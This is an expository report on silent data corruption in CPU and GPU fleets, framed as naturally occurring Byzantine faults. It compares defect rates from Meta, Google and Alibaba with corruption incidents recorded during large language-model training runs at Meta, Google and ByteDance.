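# Silent data corruption in GPU fleets as naturally occurring Byzantine faults

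## Silent data corruption, Byzantine faults and synchronized training

Silent data corruption (SDC) occurs when hardware produces a wrong result without signaling an error. The program keeps running with the bad value, and the machine's logs show nothing unusual. SDC affects both ordinary processors and the graphics processing units (GPUs) used to train large AI models. In training, one defective chip can alter the model that thousands of GPUs share, because they combine their results at every step.

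*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes a processor fault that caused files to go missing at Facebook. Before decompressing a file, the company's software calculated its size and skipped it if the result was zero. One machine sometimes calculated zero for files that were not empty, so those files never reached the output database, and the application that needed them reported lost data. Extra logging led engineers to the machine, whose system and kernel logs contained no errors. The failures looked random until the engineers ran the program in a single thread and found that core 59 computed the integer part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 every time, instead of 156. The same core correctly computed 142 for 1.1⁵², but gave 32,809 instead of 26,854 for 1.1¹⁰⁷. To find the faulty instruction, the engineers reduced 430,000 lines of machine-level code to a 60-line test,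 which then exposed more defective machines in the fleet.

The wrong answers were all ordinary numbers. Zero is a valid file size, and no one could tell from 32,809 alone that the correct value was smaller. The defect also depended on the data, so the machine would have passed a health check that used other inputs.

### Crashes, detected errors and silent errors

*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts hardware failures in GPUs at the Chinese technology company ByteDance into three kinds. The program may crash, for instance on an illegal instruction. The system may detect an error it cannot repair and stop the program before the damage spreads, which engineers call a detected unrecoverable error. Or the program may produce a wrong result with no signal that anything failed. Many faults have milder effects, and the Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-center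 hardware, also has categories for benign faults, which leave the output unchanged, and corrected faults, which the hardware repairs (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*).

In practice, a silent error can later cause a crash. In one ByteDance training run, a silent error corrupted a count of tokens (the fragments of text that a language model processes). The software used the count to plan its memory buffers, and some operations later it crashed with a size-mismatch error at a line of code that was correct. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google, defines SDC more narrowly, as a program that ends normally with the wrong output, which would exclude the ByteDance case. This report includes it because the hardware gave a wrong result and raised no error.

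### Where wrong results come from

Some chips leave the factory defective. Manufacturers test every chip, but according to Mitra and colleagues, they commonly consider more than several minutes of testing per chip impractical, and a flaw that appears only with certain inputs or at certain voltages can go undetected. Engineers call these chips test escapes. Other chips pass with a weak spot that fails only after weeks or months of use. Chips also wear out as current and heat slowly change the properties of their transistors and wires. Vendor analysis of ByteDance's defective GPUs pointed to a drift in electrical resistance inside circuits that had repeatedly done the same intensive calculations.

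*LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar et al., 2026), a study from NVIDIA and the University of Rochester, explains how a physical flaw in a chip produces a wrong number. In the simplest case, a point in the circuit stays at 0 or 1 whatever the input. A subtler flaw only slows a signal down. Every signal has to arrive before the next clock tick, and designers leave a margin for this. If a weakened transistor uses up the margin, the next part of the circuit captures the wrong value. Whether that happens can depend on the voltage, clock frequency and temperature at that moment, so the error comes and goes.

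Radiation, by contrast, causes transient faults, in which a cosmic particle flips a bit in a healthy chip without damaging it. A permanent fault is a lasting flaw that causes repeated errors on the same device, though the errors may be intermittent and far apart. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a ByteDance GPU that passed every offline test right after a reboot but was corrupting data again a month later, when the diagnostic tool reported the same memory fault as before. Companies also use these terms differently. Meta (2025) classifies load-dependent faults such as overheating as "transient", although many of them would recur on the same device.

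For a long time engineers worried mostly about radiation, unstable supply voltage and aging. Mitra and colleagues recall that around the early 2010s nobody considered test escapes, defects that manufacturing tests miss, a significant source of errors. They now estimate that such defects can cause silent data corruption in roughly one in a thousand chips in Google's fleet. Their paper and the ByteDance paper both describe faults that recur, but the Google paper emphasizes manufacturing defects, including those that surface early in a chip's life, while the ByteDance paper emphasizes cumulative wear.

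That matters a good deal for training, because errors from a defect that disturbs the same calculation repeatedly for weeks need not cancel. Many people expect neural networks to tolerate hardware errors, since training is already noisy and one bad update among many should have little effect. Tyagi and colleagues consider this reasonable for an occasional cosmic ray but doubt that it applies to a persistent defect.

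### What error-correcting codes cover

Data-center GPUs protect against flipped bits in memory with error-correcting code (ECC). When the GPU writes a value, the memory hardware computes a few check bits from it and stores them alongside. When the GPU reads the value back, the hardware recomputes the check bits and compares them with the stored ones. *The Adventure of the Errant Hardware* (Elsen, Hawthorne and Somani, 2023) describes the usual scheme, a Hamming code. If one bit has flipped, the mismatches identify it and the hardware flips it back. If two have flipped, the hardware can detect the error but not repair it, and the program halts.

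ECC does not check whether arithmetic is correct. If a defective multiplier computes 2 × 3 as 5, an example from Dixit and colleagues, the memory stores the 5 with check bits that are correct for 5. At the AI company Adept, Elsen and colleagues repeated a training run under settings that make healthy hardware produce identical numbers. The run broke down at a different point each time, yet the ECC event counts were normal. Zheng and colleagues likewise found no correlation between ECC error counts and silent corruption on ByteDance's defective GPUs.

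The general way to check arithmetic is to run the calculation twice and compare the results, which doubles the computation. Correcting an error by majority vote takes three runs, as Tung and colleagues point out. Chip designers therefore protect memory and communication links much more thoroughly than the circuits that calculate. ECC can miss even the errors it is designed to repair. Lei and colleagues caught a stored value that had changed by a single bit between writing and reading, and the ECC hardware did not react.

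### Byzantine faults

Computer scientists had a theory of components that give wrong answers long before anyone trained a model on GPUs. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) presents the problem as a story about several generals surrounding an enemy city. They must agree whether to attack or retreat, but they can communicate only by messenger, and some of them may be traitors. The loyal generals follow the agreed procedure, while the traitors can do anything. A good procedure must bring all the loyal generals to the same plan and prevent a small number of traitors from making them adopt a bad one.

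A Byzantine fault is one in which a component may behave arbitrarily, including sending plausible but false values, instead of stopping. The term comes from the Byzantine generals problem, in which generals represent components and traitors represent faulty ones. If messages carry no signatures, tolerating *m* traitors requires at least 3*m* + 1 generals in total, so more than two-thirds must be loyal.

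The case of three generals illustrates the argument. A lieutenant receives the order "attack" from his commander, but the other lieutenant tells him that the commander said "retreat". Either the other lieutenant is lying, or the commander is the traitor and gave them different orders. The first lieutenant sees the same messages either way. He must obey a loyal commander, and since he cannot tell whether the commander is loyal, he must always obey. The same reasoning applies to the other lieutenant, so a treacherous commander can send one to attack and the other to retreat. Unforgeable signatures solve this problem, because two contradictory orders signed by the commander would expose him.

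The definition of a Byzantine fault does not require a motive. Lamport and colleagues were thinking of malfunctioning computers from the start, and they used traitors to represent the worst such computers could do. They note that motive does matter for signatures, because a simple scrambling function is enough to stop a randomly failing processor from producing a valid signature by luck, but stopping a "malicious intelligence" requires cryptography.

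Most software instead assumes that a broken machine will crash or go quiet rather than give wrong answers, which engineers call the fail-stop assumption. Lamport and colleagues mention it as a common way to avoid the overhead of full Byzantine protection. *Cores that don't count* (Govindaraju, 2021) observed that most system software still relied on it implicitly nearly forty years later. The assumption is attractive because, if broken machines only ever stop, the others can notice the silence, replace the dead one and carry on from the last checkpoint (a saved copy of the program's state). A machine like the one at Facebook defeats this arrangement because its wrong answers arrive on time and look fine.

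### One step of synchronized training

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions. To process enough data, companies run several full copies of the model, called replicas, in parallel. Each replica is often spread over many GPUs, and all replicas start each step with the same weights.

The step starts with the forward pass, in which each replica runs its own share of the examples through the model and measures how wrong the predictions are. In the backward pass it works back through the layers to find the gradient, the list of numbers saying how each weight should change to reduce the error. The replicas then combine their gradients in an operation called all-reduce, which gives every replica the same result. Finally the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes, updates the weights. Elsen and colleagues condense all this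 into three equations, which in compact notation are

$$g_i = f(x_i, y_i, \theta), \qquad G = \sum_i g_i, \qquad (\theta', s') = u(\theta, s, G)$$

Here $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the examples and correct answers that replica $i$ receives, $g_i$ is its gradient, $\theta$ stands for the weights, and $s$ for the optimizer's running records of earlier gradients. Many systems average the gradients instead of summing them. Anything without a subscript should be identical on every machine. Each replica computes the new weights itself instead of receiving them from another machine, on the assumption that all the others are doing exactly the same calculation.

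In the common ring version of all-reduce, the machines form a circle and divide their gradients into chunks. Each machine passes a chunk to its neighbor, which adds its own numbers and passes the sum along, until each chunk has been fully summed on one machine. A second round of passing copies those totals to every machine. The gradient is about as big as the model (*The Life of a Token*, 2026), so the machines exchange a large amount of data.

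Data parallelism divides the examples among replicas. Tensor parallelism splits individual layers across several GPUs, each of which computes part of the layer. Pipeline parallelism places successive groups of layers on different GPUs, which pass their intermediate results down the line. Large runs combine these methods. *Parallelism Strategy Chaining for Fast Training Convergence* (2026) illustrates one combination with two replicas, each a four-stage pipeline, and a batch of 16 examples. Each replica takes eight examples and feeds them through its pipeline two at a time. Without tensor parallelism, this setup would use eight GPUs. A wrong intermediate result on one GPU first reaches its neighbors in the same pipeline. Once it has affected the gradient, the all-reduce spreads the error to the other replica.

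The Byzantine generals problem requires that the loyal generals agree on a plan and that a few traitors cannot make them adopt a bad one. All-reduce, when it works properly, meets the first condition because every replica ends up with the same total. It does not meet the second, because it adds a corrupted gradient to the sum in the same way as the correct ones. Meta warns that if the corrupted values stay within the normal range, training can appear to progress without improving the model. The classic remedy of having several processors do the same work and vote does not transfer easily either. Lamport and colleagues stated that voting works only if all the healthy processors start from the same input. Replicas work on different examples, so their gradients differ even when every chip is sound, and a disagreement alone does not show that a chip is faulty.

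Three questions follow. The first is how often defective chips corrupt gradients. A count of bad chips does not answer it, because a chip like Facebook's gives right answers for most inputs. The second is how far a wrong value spreads, and whether later training steps correct for it or compound it. The third is what experience with accidental faults can teach about defending a training run against an attacker. Someone who controlled one replica could send the same kind of plausible false gradient that a defective GPU sends by accident, and could also choose its size and timing.

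## Surveys of processor fleets at Google, Meta and Alibaba

The best evidence on how many chips are defective comes from companies that test the huge numbers of chips in their own data centers. Most of this work covers central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors in servers. The most commonly quoted rate is one defective device in a thousand.

### The one-in-a-thousand figure

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, started investigating silent corruption in 2018. By early 2021 its engineers had tested hundreds of thousands of machines and found hundreds of CPUs that corrupted data, including the one that lost files during decompression. Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues gave no exact counts in their 2021 paper. If the engineers found 200 to 900 faulty CPUs in 200,000 to 900,000 machines, the rate could be between 0.2 and 4.5 per thousand machines.

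*Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (Dixit, Boyle and colleagues, 2022) explicitly gave the rate as one in a thousand devices, citing the 2021 paper. By then Meta had about three years of test data from a fleet of millions of machines. Its engineers ran calculations with known answers, either while a machine was out of service for maintenance or in bursts of less than a second alongside its normal work. They quarantined any machine that gave a wrong answer and investigated it further. The maintenance tests took five to six months to reach nearly the whole fleet, and a device that passed could still fail later. One device did the same calculation correctly every day for six months and then got it wrong.

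In Google's first account, *Cores that don't count*, Govindaraju and colleagues call a core (one of the calculating units inside a CPU) "mercurial" if it sometimes computes wrongly. They withheld the exact rate for business reasons, but the blog post *Unreliability At Scale* (2021) quotes a passage that puts it at "a few mercurial cores per several thousand machines", similar to Facebook's. Google noticed the problem when a data-analysis system began giving wrong answers after a correct change to a low-level library. The change made servers rely more on instructions they had rarely used, and a small group of machines repeatedly executed those instructions incorrectly.

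One of Google's cores encrypted text incorrectly, but the same core could decrypt the result back to the original text. Decrypting it on any other core produced gibberish. A self-test that encrypts and decrypts on the same core would therefore have missed the fault.

### Testing for defects nobody has seen before

A fleet survey finds only the errors that its tests provoke. To provoke more, Google built a tool, described in *SiliFuzz* (Serebryany, Lifantsev and colleagues, 2021), that adapts fuzzing to CPUs. Fuzzing tests software with large numbers of generated inputs and keeps any input that makes the program run code no earlier input had reached. Google did not have the CPU makers' designs, so its engineers fuzzed programs that imitate a CPU or decode its instructions. They assumed that inputs that exercise unusual parts of these programs would often exercise unusual parts of the real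 chip.

This gave them, together with some randomly generated sequences, about 500,000 tiny test programs. A typical one contains less than 100 bytes of code and runs in microseconds. Google stored each with the final state it should leave in the processor and memory, and treated any other final state as a possible defect. The tests run in the background on working machines, on four logical cores at a time for up to two minutes. (A logical core is one of the two processing threads that share a physical core.)

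Google counted a machine as defective only if the same problem recurred on the same core or cores over several days. No other Google tool had detected about 45% of the defects that SiliFuzz found by that standard. Some machines failed almost immediately, while others needed days of processor time before the first error. A screening session that uses four logical cores for two minutes would have to be repeated 180 times to provide one day of processor time, so a slower defect could go undetected through many rounds of screening. Serebryany and colleagues give no defect rate for the fleet, but their results suggest that a count based on Google's earlier tools would have been too low.

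*ITHICA* (Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of Stanford and Google, found that SiliFuzz also misses some defective servers. The team modified ordinary programs so that the processor executes an instruction twice and compares the results. The results always match on a healthy chip but may differ on a defective one, because the error can depend on what else the chip was doing at that moment. The team ran these programs on more than 3,000 servers that Google suspected or already knew to be defective, drawn from a fleet of several million, and detected defects in 100 of them. The new checks caught 39% more defective servers than the same programs' built-in checks of their final output, and 69% more than SiliFuzz.

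Only one of the defective servers analyzed produced errors in a test of a single instruction. The others needed longer sequences, in some cases whole programs. The same defect could also affect several types of instruction, at rates that differed by a factor of up to a million. Vavelidou and colleagues cite *PinDrop* (2026), a survey of Meta's fleet by Deutsch, Dixit and colleagues, to explain that synthetic tests fall short because real programs use complicated processor features in ways that are hard to imitate.

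### Alibaba's count of a million CPUs

The most exact published rate comes from Alibaba Cloud. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report testing more than one million CPUs over 32 months, in 28 data centers across 14 countries. The 633 tests came from the chips' manufacturer and ranged from one instruction in a loop to pieces of application code. They found that 3.61 in every 10,000 CPUs caused silent corruption. When the engineers could not determine why a chip failed, they returned it to the manufacturer, which confirmed every faulty processor in the count.

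Alibaba tests each CPU when it arrives from the factory, when it reaches the data center, and after installing a new operating system, before the machine enters service. It then tests machines in service regularly, and one round of the whole fleet takes months. The first three stages found 0.326 faulty CPUs per thousand, about 90% of the total, and the regular tests found another 0.035 per thousand. Some of the CPUs that failed the regular tests had already passed several rounds of them.

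Testing at the reinstallation stage, which follows two earlier rounds, found almost two-thirds of the faulty CPUs. The share may be this high because many older chips missed the delivery tests. The fleet includes processors from as far back as 2017, but the testing program began only in January 2021.

The rate of faulty processors ranged from 0.008 to 0.929 per thousand across chip designs. The lowest figure probably represents fewer than ten faulty processors, since Alibaba tested hundreds of thousands of each design, but the spread is too wide to dismiss as noise. Newer designs did not have lower rates than older ones.

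Wang and colleagues kept 27 faulty processors for closer study. The defect affected a single core in about half of them and all cores in the rest. SiliFuzz had found a single physical core at fault in about 70% of cases, and many failing cores in only a handful. The Alibaba team suspects the results differ because its tests are better at exposing errors in how cores share data. Some defects were easy to reproduce once the engineers knew which test to run. In 51.2% of the failing combinations of processor and test, errors occurred more than once a minute.

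Other faults were much harder to reproduce because they depended on heat. One processor, which idled at about 45°C, failed a particular test only above 59°C, a normal working temperature. Days of testing below 59°C produced no errors. On another, a test failed only if a more demanding one had run first and warmed the chip. A software update reduced the errors on one processor without changing the tests, because the new version ran more efficiently and generated less heat.

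### Chips that pass the factory's tests

According to Mitra and colleagues, the industry expects at most 100 to 500 per million ordinary compute chips to pass factory tests despite a defect, counted over the chips' whole lifetime. Google's estimate for its own fleet is about 5,000 per million, 10 to 50 times as many. Mitra and colleagues say this holds for every type of compute chip. About a fifth of these test escapes, or 1,000 per million, cause silent corruption.

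The larger figure comes from chips that vendors replaced, excluding replacements for design bugs and analog circuit problems. Google's engineers had flagged these chips because of failed tests, crashes, hardware error reports or wrong results in applications. They later tested some of the replaced chips more extensively, and counted a chip as a source of silent corruption if they found a correct program that gave wrong output on it.

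This method may count healthy chips as defective, because most replaced chips never get a full diagnosis. Google sends fewer than 10% of its defective chips back to vendors for analysis, and the vendors could not reproduce any fault in 36% of those. Even if 36% of all the chips in the estimate were healthy, the remaining 3,200 per million would be more than six times the upper end of the target. This check is rough because Google does not choose the returned chips at random, but it suggests that misdiagnosis alone cannot explain the gap.

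Mitra and colleagues blame the tests as well as the few minutes available for them. Factories generate many test patterns from simplified models of a fault, such as a point stuck at 0 or 1, but real defects often behave differently. For one class of defects, the paper cites an estimate that more than 90% of detections happen by luck, not through the fault that the test was designed to expose. Checking every combination of voltage, temperature and clock frequency would also cost too much. Some chips are good enough to pass when new, and 29% of the returned chips failed tests that they had passed at the factory.

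Longer testing in the data center helps, but Google has no reliable way of knowing when to stop. Several times, its engineers saw new detections decline and thought their tests were comprehensive, then found many more defective chips when they added tests.

Mitra and colleagues report how Google found defective machines on one widely used server platform. A few days of testing before deployment caught 12%, and later testing caught 29%. Crash records and other suspicious events led to another 49%, and checks inside applications found the remaining 10%. Repeated operating system crashes on the same core but in different parts of the code suggest a hardware defect, since a software bug would tend to cause crashes in the same code on any core. In more than 70% of such cases, further tests showed that the core also corrupted data silently. A chip that silently corrupts data may therefore also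 cause crashes, so operators who look only for wrong results miss useful evidence.

### Comparing the rates

| Source | What the operator counted | Evidence | Per thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's 2021 paper | CPUs that corrupt data | Tests on hundreds of thousands of machines | 0.2 to 4.5, from rounded counts |
| Govindaraju, 2021 | Faulty cores per thousand machines | Production incidents and testing | Around 1 |
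| Dixit and colleagues, 2022 | Devices that corrupt data | Repeated tests over about three years | About 1 |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | CPUs with a fault confirmed by the manufacturer | 633 tests, before and during service | 0.361 (0.008 to 0.929 by chip design) |
| Mitra and colleagues, 2025 | Chips that cause silent corruption | Extended tests of replaced chips | About 1 (0.318 to 1.857 by platform) |
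| Mitra and colleagues, 2025 | All test escapes, silent or not | Chip replacements | About 5 |
| Meta, 2025 | Devices, with reference to AI accelerators | None given | About 1 |

The agreement around one per thousand is weaker than it looks because three of the entries are Meta's, and the figure in the 2022 paper comes from the 2021 one. Google's first estimate was also deliberately imprecise. The strongest independent support is Google's later estimate, which covers 11 hardware platforms.

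Alibaba's rate is about a third of that, and Wang and colleagues consider it consistent with the other two companies' figures but more precise. It is more precise about what Alibaba's tests found, but the lower rate doesn't necessarily mean that Alibaba's chips are better, since the companies tested for different lengths of time and with different programs. In one Alibaba environment with tens of thousands of CPUs, 560 of the 633 tests never detected an error, so every detection there came from the other 73. A different selection of tests could easily have given a different rate.

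The mix of chip generations could also account for the gap. Rates vary by a factor of more than 100 across Alibaba's chip designs and by a factor of almost six across Google's platforms. Even Google's own platforms are hard to rank, because the older ones have had more years to develop and reveal defects, and Google's tests have improved.

A single test measures how many chips are faulty on that day. Repeated testing also catches chips that fail later, like the Meta device that failed after six months, and gives intermittent faults more chances to appear. This may help explain why Alibaba found 90% of its faulty CPUs before they entered service, while Google found only 12% of its defective machines in tests before service. Google's total also includes machines found through crashes and application checks. Without those machines, the share found before service rises to about 30%, still far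 below Alibaba's.

The companies required different levels of proof. Alibaba counted only processors whose faults the manufacturer had confirmed. Vendors failed to reproduce a fault in more than a third of the chips that Google sent back, so a rule like Alibaba's would probably have lowered Google's count. All these rates are best read as minimums, although Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a few of their positives could be false.

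### From CPUs to GPUs

Meta applied the one-in-a-thousand figure to AI hardware in July 2025. Its engineers wrote that the industry had historically reduced bit flips from soft errors, such as those caused by cosmic rays, to one fault per million devices. They said that with denser silicon in accelerators (GPUs and other chips built for AI calculations), silent corruption now occurs at about one fault per thousand devices.

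Meta did not say how many accelerators it had tested, or for how long. Dixit and colleagues had compared the same two numbers in a 2022 paper mostly about CPUs, where one in a million was a rate that earlier researchers had assumed in their models. The comparison also sets the share of chips that have a permanent defect against a rate of cosmic-ray errors, which means little without a period of time. Meta's statement is good evidence that its engineers see the problem in accelerators too, but poor evidence that they measured its rate there separately.

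Google provides firmer evidence. Mitra and colleagues inserted checks into thousands of training jobs, covering 1% of their running time, and measured how often known defective accelerators gave wrong results. The median was 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 45 days per chip. Defective CPUs running a large set of tests had a median of 820,000, or about one every 51 days. These similar rates suggest that defective accelerators err about as often as defective CPUs.

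Alibaba's rates were higher, with many errors occurring more than once a minute, because it was repeating a test that it already knew the processor would fail. Google averaged over many kinds of work, most of which a given defect does not affect. Google's measure is more relevant to training.

Some CPU findings should also apply to GPUs because they follow from how chips are made and used. The clearest example is that errors depend on data and temperature, which is a reason to test GPUs under realistic load. Other findings apply less well. Eight of the 27 processors that Alibaba studied had defects in the mechanisms that keep data consistent between CPU cores, and GPUs organize that work differently. CPU test programs also provide little information about the matrix circuits that do most of the arithmetic in training.

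The size of the errors may differ as well. On Alibaba's CPUs, flipped bits were usually in the fraction part of a floating-point number, which holds its finer digits, and for a given processor and test, the flips tended to recur at the same positions. In 64-bit numbers, 99.9% of the errors changed the value by less than 0.02%. In 32-bit numbers, about 80% changed it by less than 5%. Much of AI training uses shorter numbers, such as the common 16-bit format bfloat16. This format has only seven fraction bits, so flipping even the last one changes a value by 0.4% to 0.8%. Meta also says that errors do more damage when each bit carries more information.

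Training also changes what a given defect rate means, since one job depends on so many chips at once. If a share *p* of chips is defective and a run uses *N* of them, the chance that it includes at least one defective chip is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^N$$

provided that defects strike chips independently. For 10,000 GPUs, Meta's rate makes a defective chip practically certain, and Alibaba's overall rate gives 97%. The threefold disagreement between the companies hardly matters at this scale. Screening matters much more. If the only defective chips left in service were those that Alibaba's regular tests later caught, 0.035 per thousand, the chance would fall to about 29%.

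If one chip per thousand is defective, such a run on 10,000 accelerators would include ten defective chips. At Google's median error rate, they would together produce a wrong output roughly every four and a half days. A few very bad chips could make errors much more frequent, and good screening would reduce them. Some of the wrong outputs would also never reach a gradient.

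## Corruption recorded during large training runs

Records from training runs at Meta, Google and ByteDance roughly support the estimate from the fleet surveys, but each company counted something different, and most counted only the corruption their engineers noticed.

### What the companies counted

Meta trained Llama 3 405B, a language model with 405 billion weights released in 2024, on 16,384 NVIDIA H100 GPUs. During 54 days of this training, Meta's engineers logged 466 interruptions, including 47 planned for maintenance or changes to the setup. They attributed six of the 419 unexpected interruptions (1.4%) to silent data corruption. Software bugs caused 54 of the unexpected interruptions. Meta listed silent corruption among suspected rather than confirmed hardware problems, so the six attributions rest on the engineers' judgment.

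Later papers, including the one by Zheng and colleagues, cite this run as evidence that hardware fails every 2.78 hours at such a scale. That interval is 54 days divided by all 466 interruptions, including planned ones. Confirmed and suspected hardware problems made up about 78% of the unexpected interruptions, or roughly one every four hours.

Google trained its first Gemini models on tensor processing units (TPUs), accelerators of its own design. According to Google's *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on the models, its engineers considered silent corruption "extremely rare" but expected it to affect training "every week or two" at that scale. Google did not publish the number of chips, but it disclosed that the largest model, Gemini Ultra, ran on groups of 4,096 chips in several data centers. With only two groups, the forecast would mean one event per 1.4 to 2.8 million chip-hours,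 and more groups would mean more chip-hours per event.

For Gemini 2.5, Google published a measurement. It trained these models on several groups of 8,960 newer TPUs, and its software immediately repeated any step whose metrics looked suspicious. About 0.25% of steps needed a repeat because of suspected silent corruption, and 6% of the repeats exposed genuine hardware corruption, according to Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025). The share of all steps with confirmed corruption was therefore

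$$0.0025 \times 0.06 = 0.00015,$$

or about one step in 6,700. The other 94% of repeats were false alarms. Steps whose metrics looked normal did not trigger a repeat, so the true share could be higher.

Meta has since published a log from a run on about 32,000 GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) attributes 37 of the run's 678 unexpected interruptions (5.5%) to "Numerics/Silent Data Corruption". This category also includes interruptions that occurred because a calculation returned NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined operation such as zero divided by zero). Engineers traced all 37 interruptions to seven servers. Bugs in the training code are an unlikely explanation, because they would tend to affect many servers.

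In one of these cases, 32 consecutive weights out of two trillion jumped by more than ten million. All 32 were in one small part of a single layer. The engineers looked up which server held that part and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools. Meta caught some of its silent corruption only by evaluating the model, so the errors had already reached the weights.

The most systematic count comes from ByteDance. Lei and colleagues describe Aegis, a monitoring system that checks selected calculations during training and confirms a suspected error before reporting it. During 35 million GPU-hours, it detected 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. Only three incidents caused a visible training failure, such as an unexpected NaN. All 13 GPUs had passed ByteDance's stress tests before entering service.

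Every fault that Aegis detected recurred on the same GPU, seconds to days later. The engineers traced the errors to calculation and memory and found none in communication between GPUs. In one incident, during a run on around 10,000 GPUs, the loss (the measure of prediction error that training tries to reduce) and the gradient norm both rose sharply before the engineers removed the faulty GPU and resumed training.

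### Converting the counts to rates

Dividing the total running time by the number of events puts most of these records on a common scale. For Llama 3 the calculation is

$$\frac{16{,}384 \text{ GPUs} \times 54 \text{ days} \times 24 \text{ hours}}{6 \text{ interruptions}} \approx 3.5 \text{ million GPU-hours per interruption.}$$

For Aegis, 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours works out to one per 1.9 million GPU-hours. A run on 16,384 GPUs uses about 393,000 GPU-hours a day, so it would have an interruption every nine days at the Llama 3 rate, or an incident every five days at the Aegis rate.

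Meta's 32,000-GPU run had an estimated one interruption from numerical errors or silent corruption per 1.5 million GPU-hours. Meta did not publish the run's length, so this estimate uses other figures from the paper. The run had 678 interruptions, at an average of 2.3 per 1,000 servers per day, which works out to about 295,000 server-days. If each server held eight GPUs, as in the Llama 3 cluster, the run used about 57 million GPU-hours and lasted some 74 days.

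| Record | What the company counted | GPU-hours or chip-hours per event | Days between events on 16,384 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | Interruptions attributed to silent corruption | 3.5 million | 9 |
| Gemini 1.0, Google | Expected events | At least 1.4 to 2.8 million | At least 3.5 to 7 |
| Gemini 2.5, Google | Steps with confirmed corruption | Unknown (one step in 6,700) | Unknown |
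| Salpekar and colleagues | Interruptions from numerical errors or silent corruption | About 1.5 million | 4 |
| Salpekar and colleagues | Servers behind those interruptions | About 8 million | 21 |
| Lei and colleagues | Confirmed incidents | 1.9 million | 5 |
| Lei and colleagues | Faulty GPUs | 2.7 million | 7 |
| Lei and colleagues | Incidents visible as training failures | 11.7 million | 30 |

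These rates measure different things. An interruption enters the log when a job stops and someone identifies the cause. One defective machine can cause several interruptions, and the seven servers in Meta's newer log caused an average of five each. An Aegis incident is an error that the software has confirmed, whether or not the job stopped. The same GPU can have more than one incident, which is why there were more incidents than faulty GPUs.

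Google counted corrupted steps, which comes closest to measuring how often hardware corrupts the gradient. Google has not published the length of a step, so its figure can't be converted directly to an hourly rate. Meta's steps take about 20 seconds on average, according to Salpekar and colleagues. If Google's steps took as long, its run would have had a confirmed corrupted step about every 37 hours. New faults would have been less frequent, because one chip could corrupt several steps in the few minutes Google needed to find and exclude it.

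The share of interruptions attributed to corruption is a poor measure of how often corruption occurs, because it also depends on how often everything else fails. Between Meta's two logs, that share almost quadrupled, from 1.4% to 5.5%, but the rate per GPU-hour only a little more than doubled, even though the newer category is broader. The share grew faster partly because Meta had greatly reduced other failures, especially those from faulty GPU compute hardware, which used to be the top cause.

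The difference between the Llama 3 and Aegis rates could also be due to chance, because the Llama 3 run had only six interruptions attributed to silent data corruption in 54 days. If such interruptions occur independently and at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval for the average time between them is 4 to 25 days, which includes Aegis's five days. Repeated errors from the same machine make the true uncertainty larger.

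The rates are nevertheless close to what the surveys imply. If one accelerator in a thousand is defective and each defective one errs about every 45 days, as in Google's tests, a fleet should produce one wrong output per 1.1 million accelerator-hours. The measured intervals between incidents or interruptions are about 1.5 to 3 times as long. This is plausible because the companies screen out some bad chips beforehand and miss some errors afterward. The agreement could still be partly luck, because a wrong output is not the same as an incident or an interruption.

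The training records also allow a rough check on the share of defective chips. Seven faulty servers among about 4,000 would mean roughly 0.2 defective GPUs per thousand if each faulty server had one defective GPU. ByteDance did not publish how many GPUs Aegis monitored. If a fixed pool of 10,000 had supplied all 35 million GPU-hours over almost five months, the 13 faulty GPUs would amount to 1.3 per thousand. A larger pool would lower that figure.

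### Why logs of interruptions undercount

An error stops a job or visibly disturbs the loss only if it is large enough or strikes in the wrong place. Most of the incidents Aegis confirmed had neither effect. From visible failures alone, ByteDance would have known of only three incidents, or one per 11.7 million GPU-hours. On 16,384 GPUs, that is one a month, a sixth of the rate the monitoring system measured.

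If the same proportion held for Llama 3, Meta's six interruptions would represent 36 incidents, or one every day and a half. This figure is only illustrative, because three visible incidents are too few to give a reliable proportion, and the two companies may have screened their GPUs differently or recognized different symptoms. But it shows how much the estimated rate of corruption depends on errors that don't interrupt training and so aren't in an interruption log.

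Logs that sort failures by symptom contain even less information about corruption. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu et al., 2025) counts the incidents in 778,135 language-model training jobs over three months but has no category for silent corruption. The closest category is NaN values, with 148 incidents, about 0.3% of the total. In the last month of the survey, jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs had four NaN incidents. Three came from infrastructure, which includes software and storage as well as chips, and one came from the engineers' own code.

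Zheng and colleagues cite a larger number from the same survey, 6,096 "implicit" failures, next to the figures from Llama 3 and Gemini, but that number does not measure silent corruption. According to Wan and colleagues, 5,506 of those failures were jobs that stopped making progress and 442 were slowdowns, both of which can have many causes. The remaining 148 were the NaN incidents.

In 19 ByteDance jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs each, 1.23% of failures required the company's last-resort diagnostic procedure, which repeats the job on different groups of machines. ByteDance uses it when simpler tests, a restart and a return to older code have not resolved the problem. The figure is a rough guide to how often engineers had to look for silent corruption. Some of these failures may have had other causes, and corruption that produced no failure would not have led engineers to use the procedure.

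Aegis also misses errors. To limit the slowdown to 0.86%, ByteDance ran one of its two kinds of check on only a sample of calculations. The other kind, which tests whether two executions of the same calculation match exactly, found 12 of the 18 incidents. Some operations had no check. Investigating unexplained failures led ByteDance to one more faulty GPU, which had corrupted a calculation outside the part of the model that Aegis monitored.

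Another GPU triggered six warnings in a month, but the company's offline tools could not reproduce the fault. Lei and colleagues also occasionally repeated whole training tasks, and the losses matched. This makes many missed faults less likely, but a GPU that rarely errs could pass such a test many times. They acknowledge that they cannot rule out further errors.

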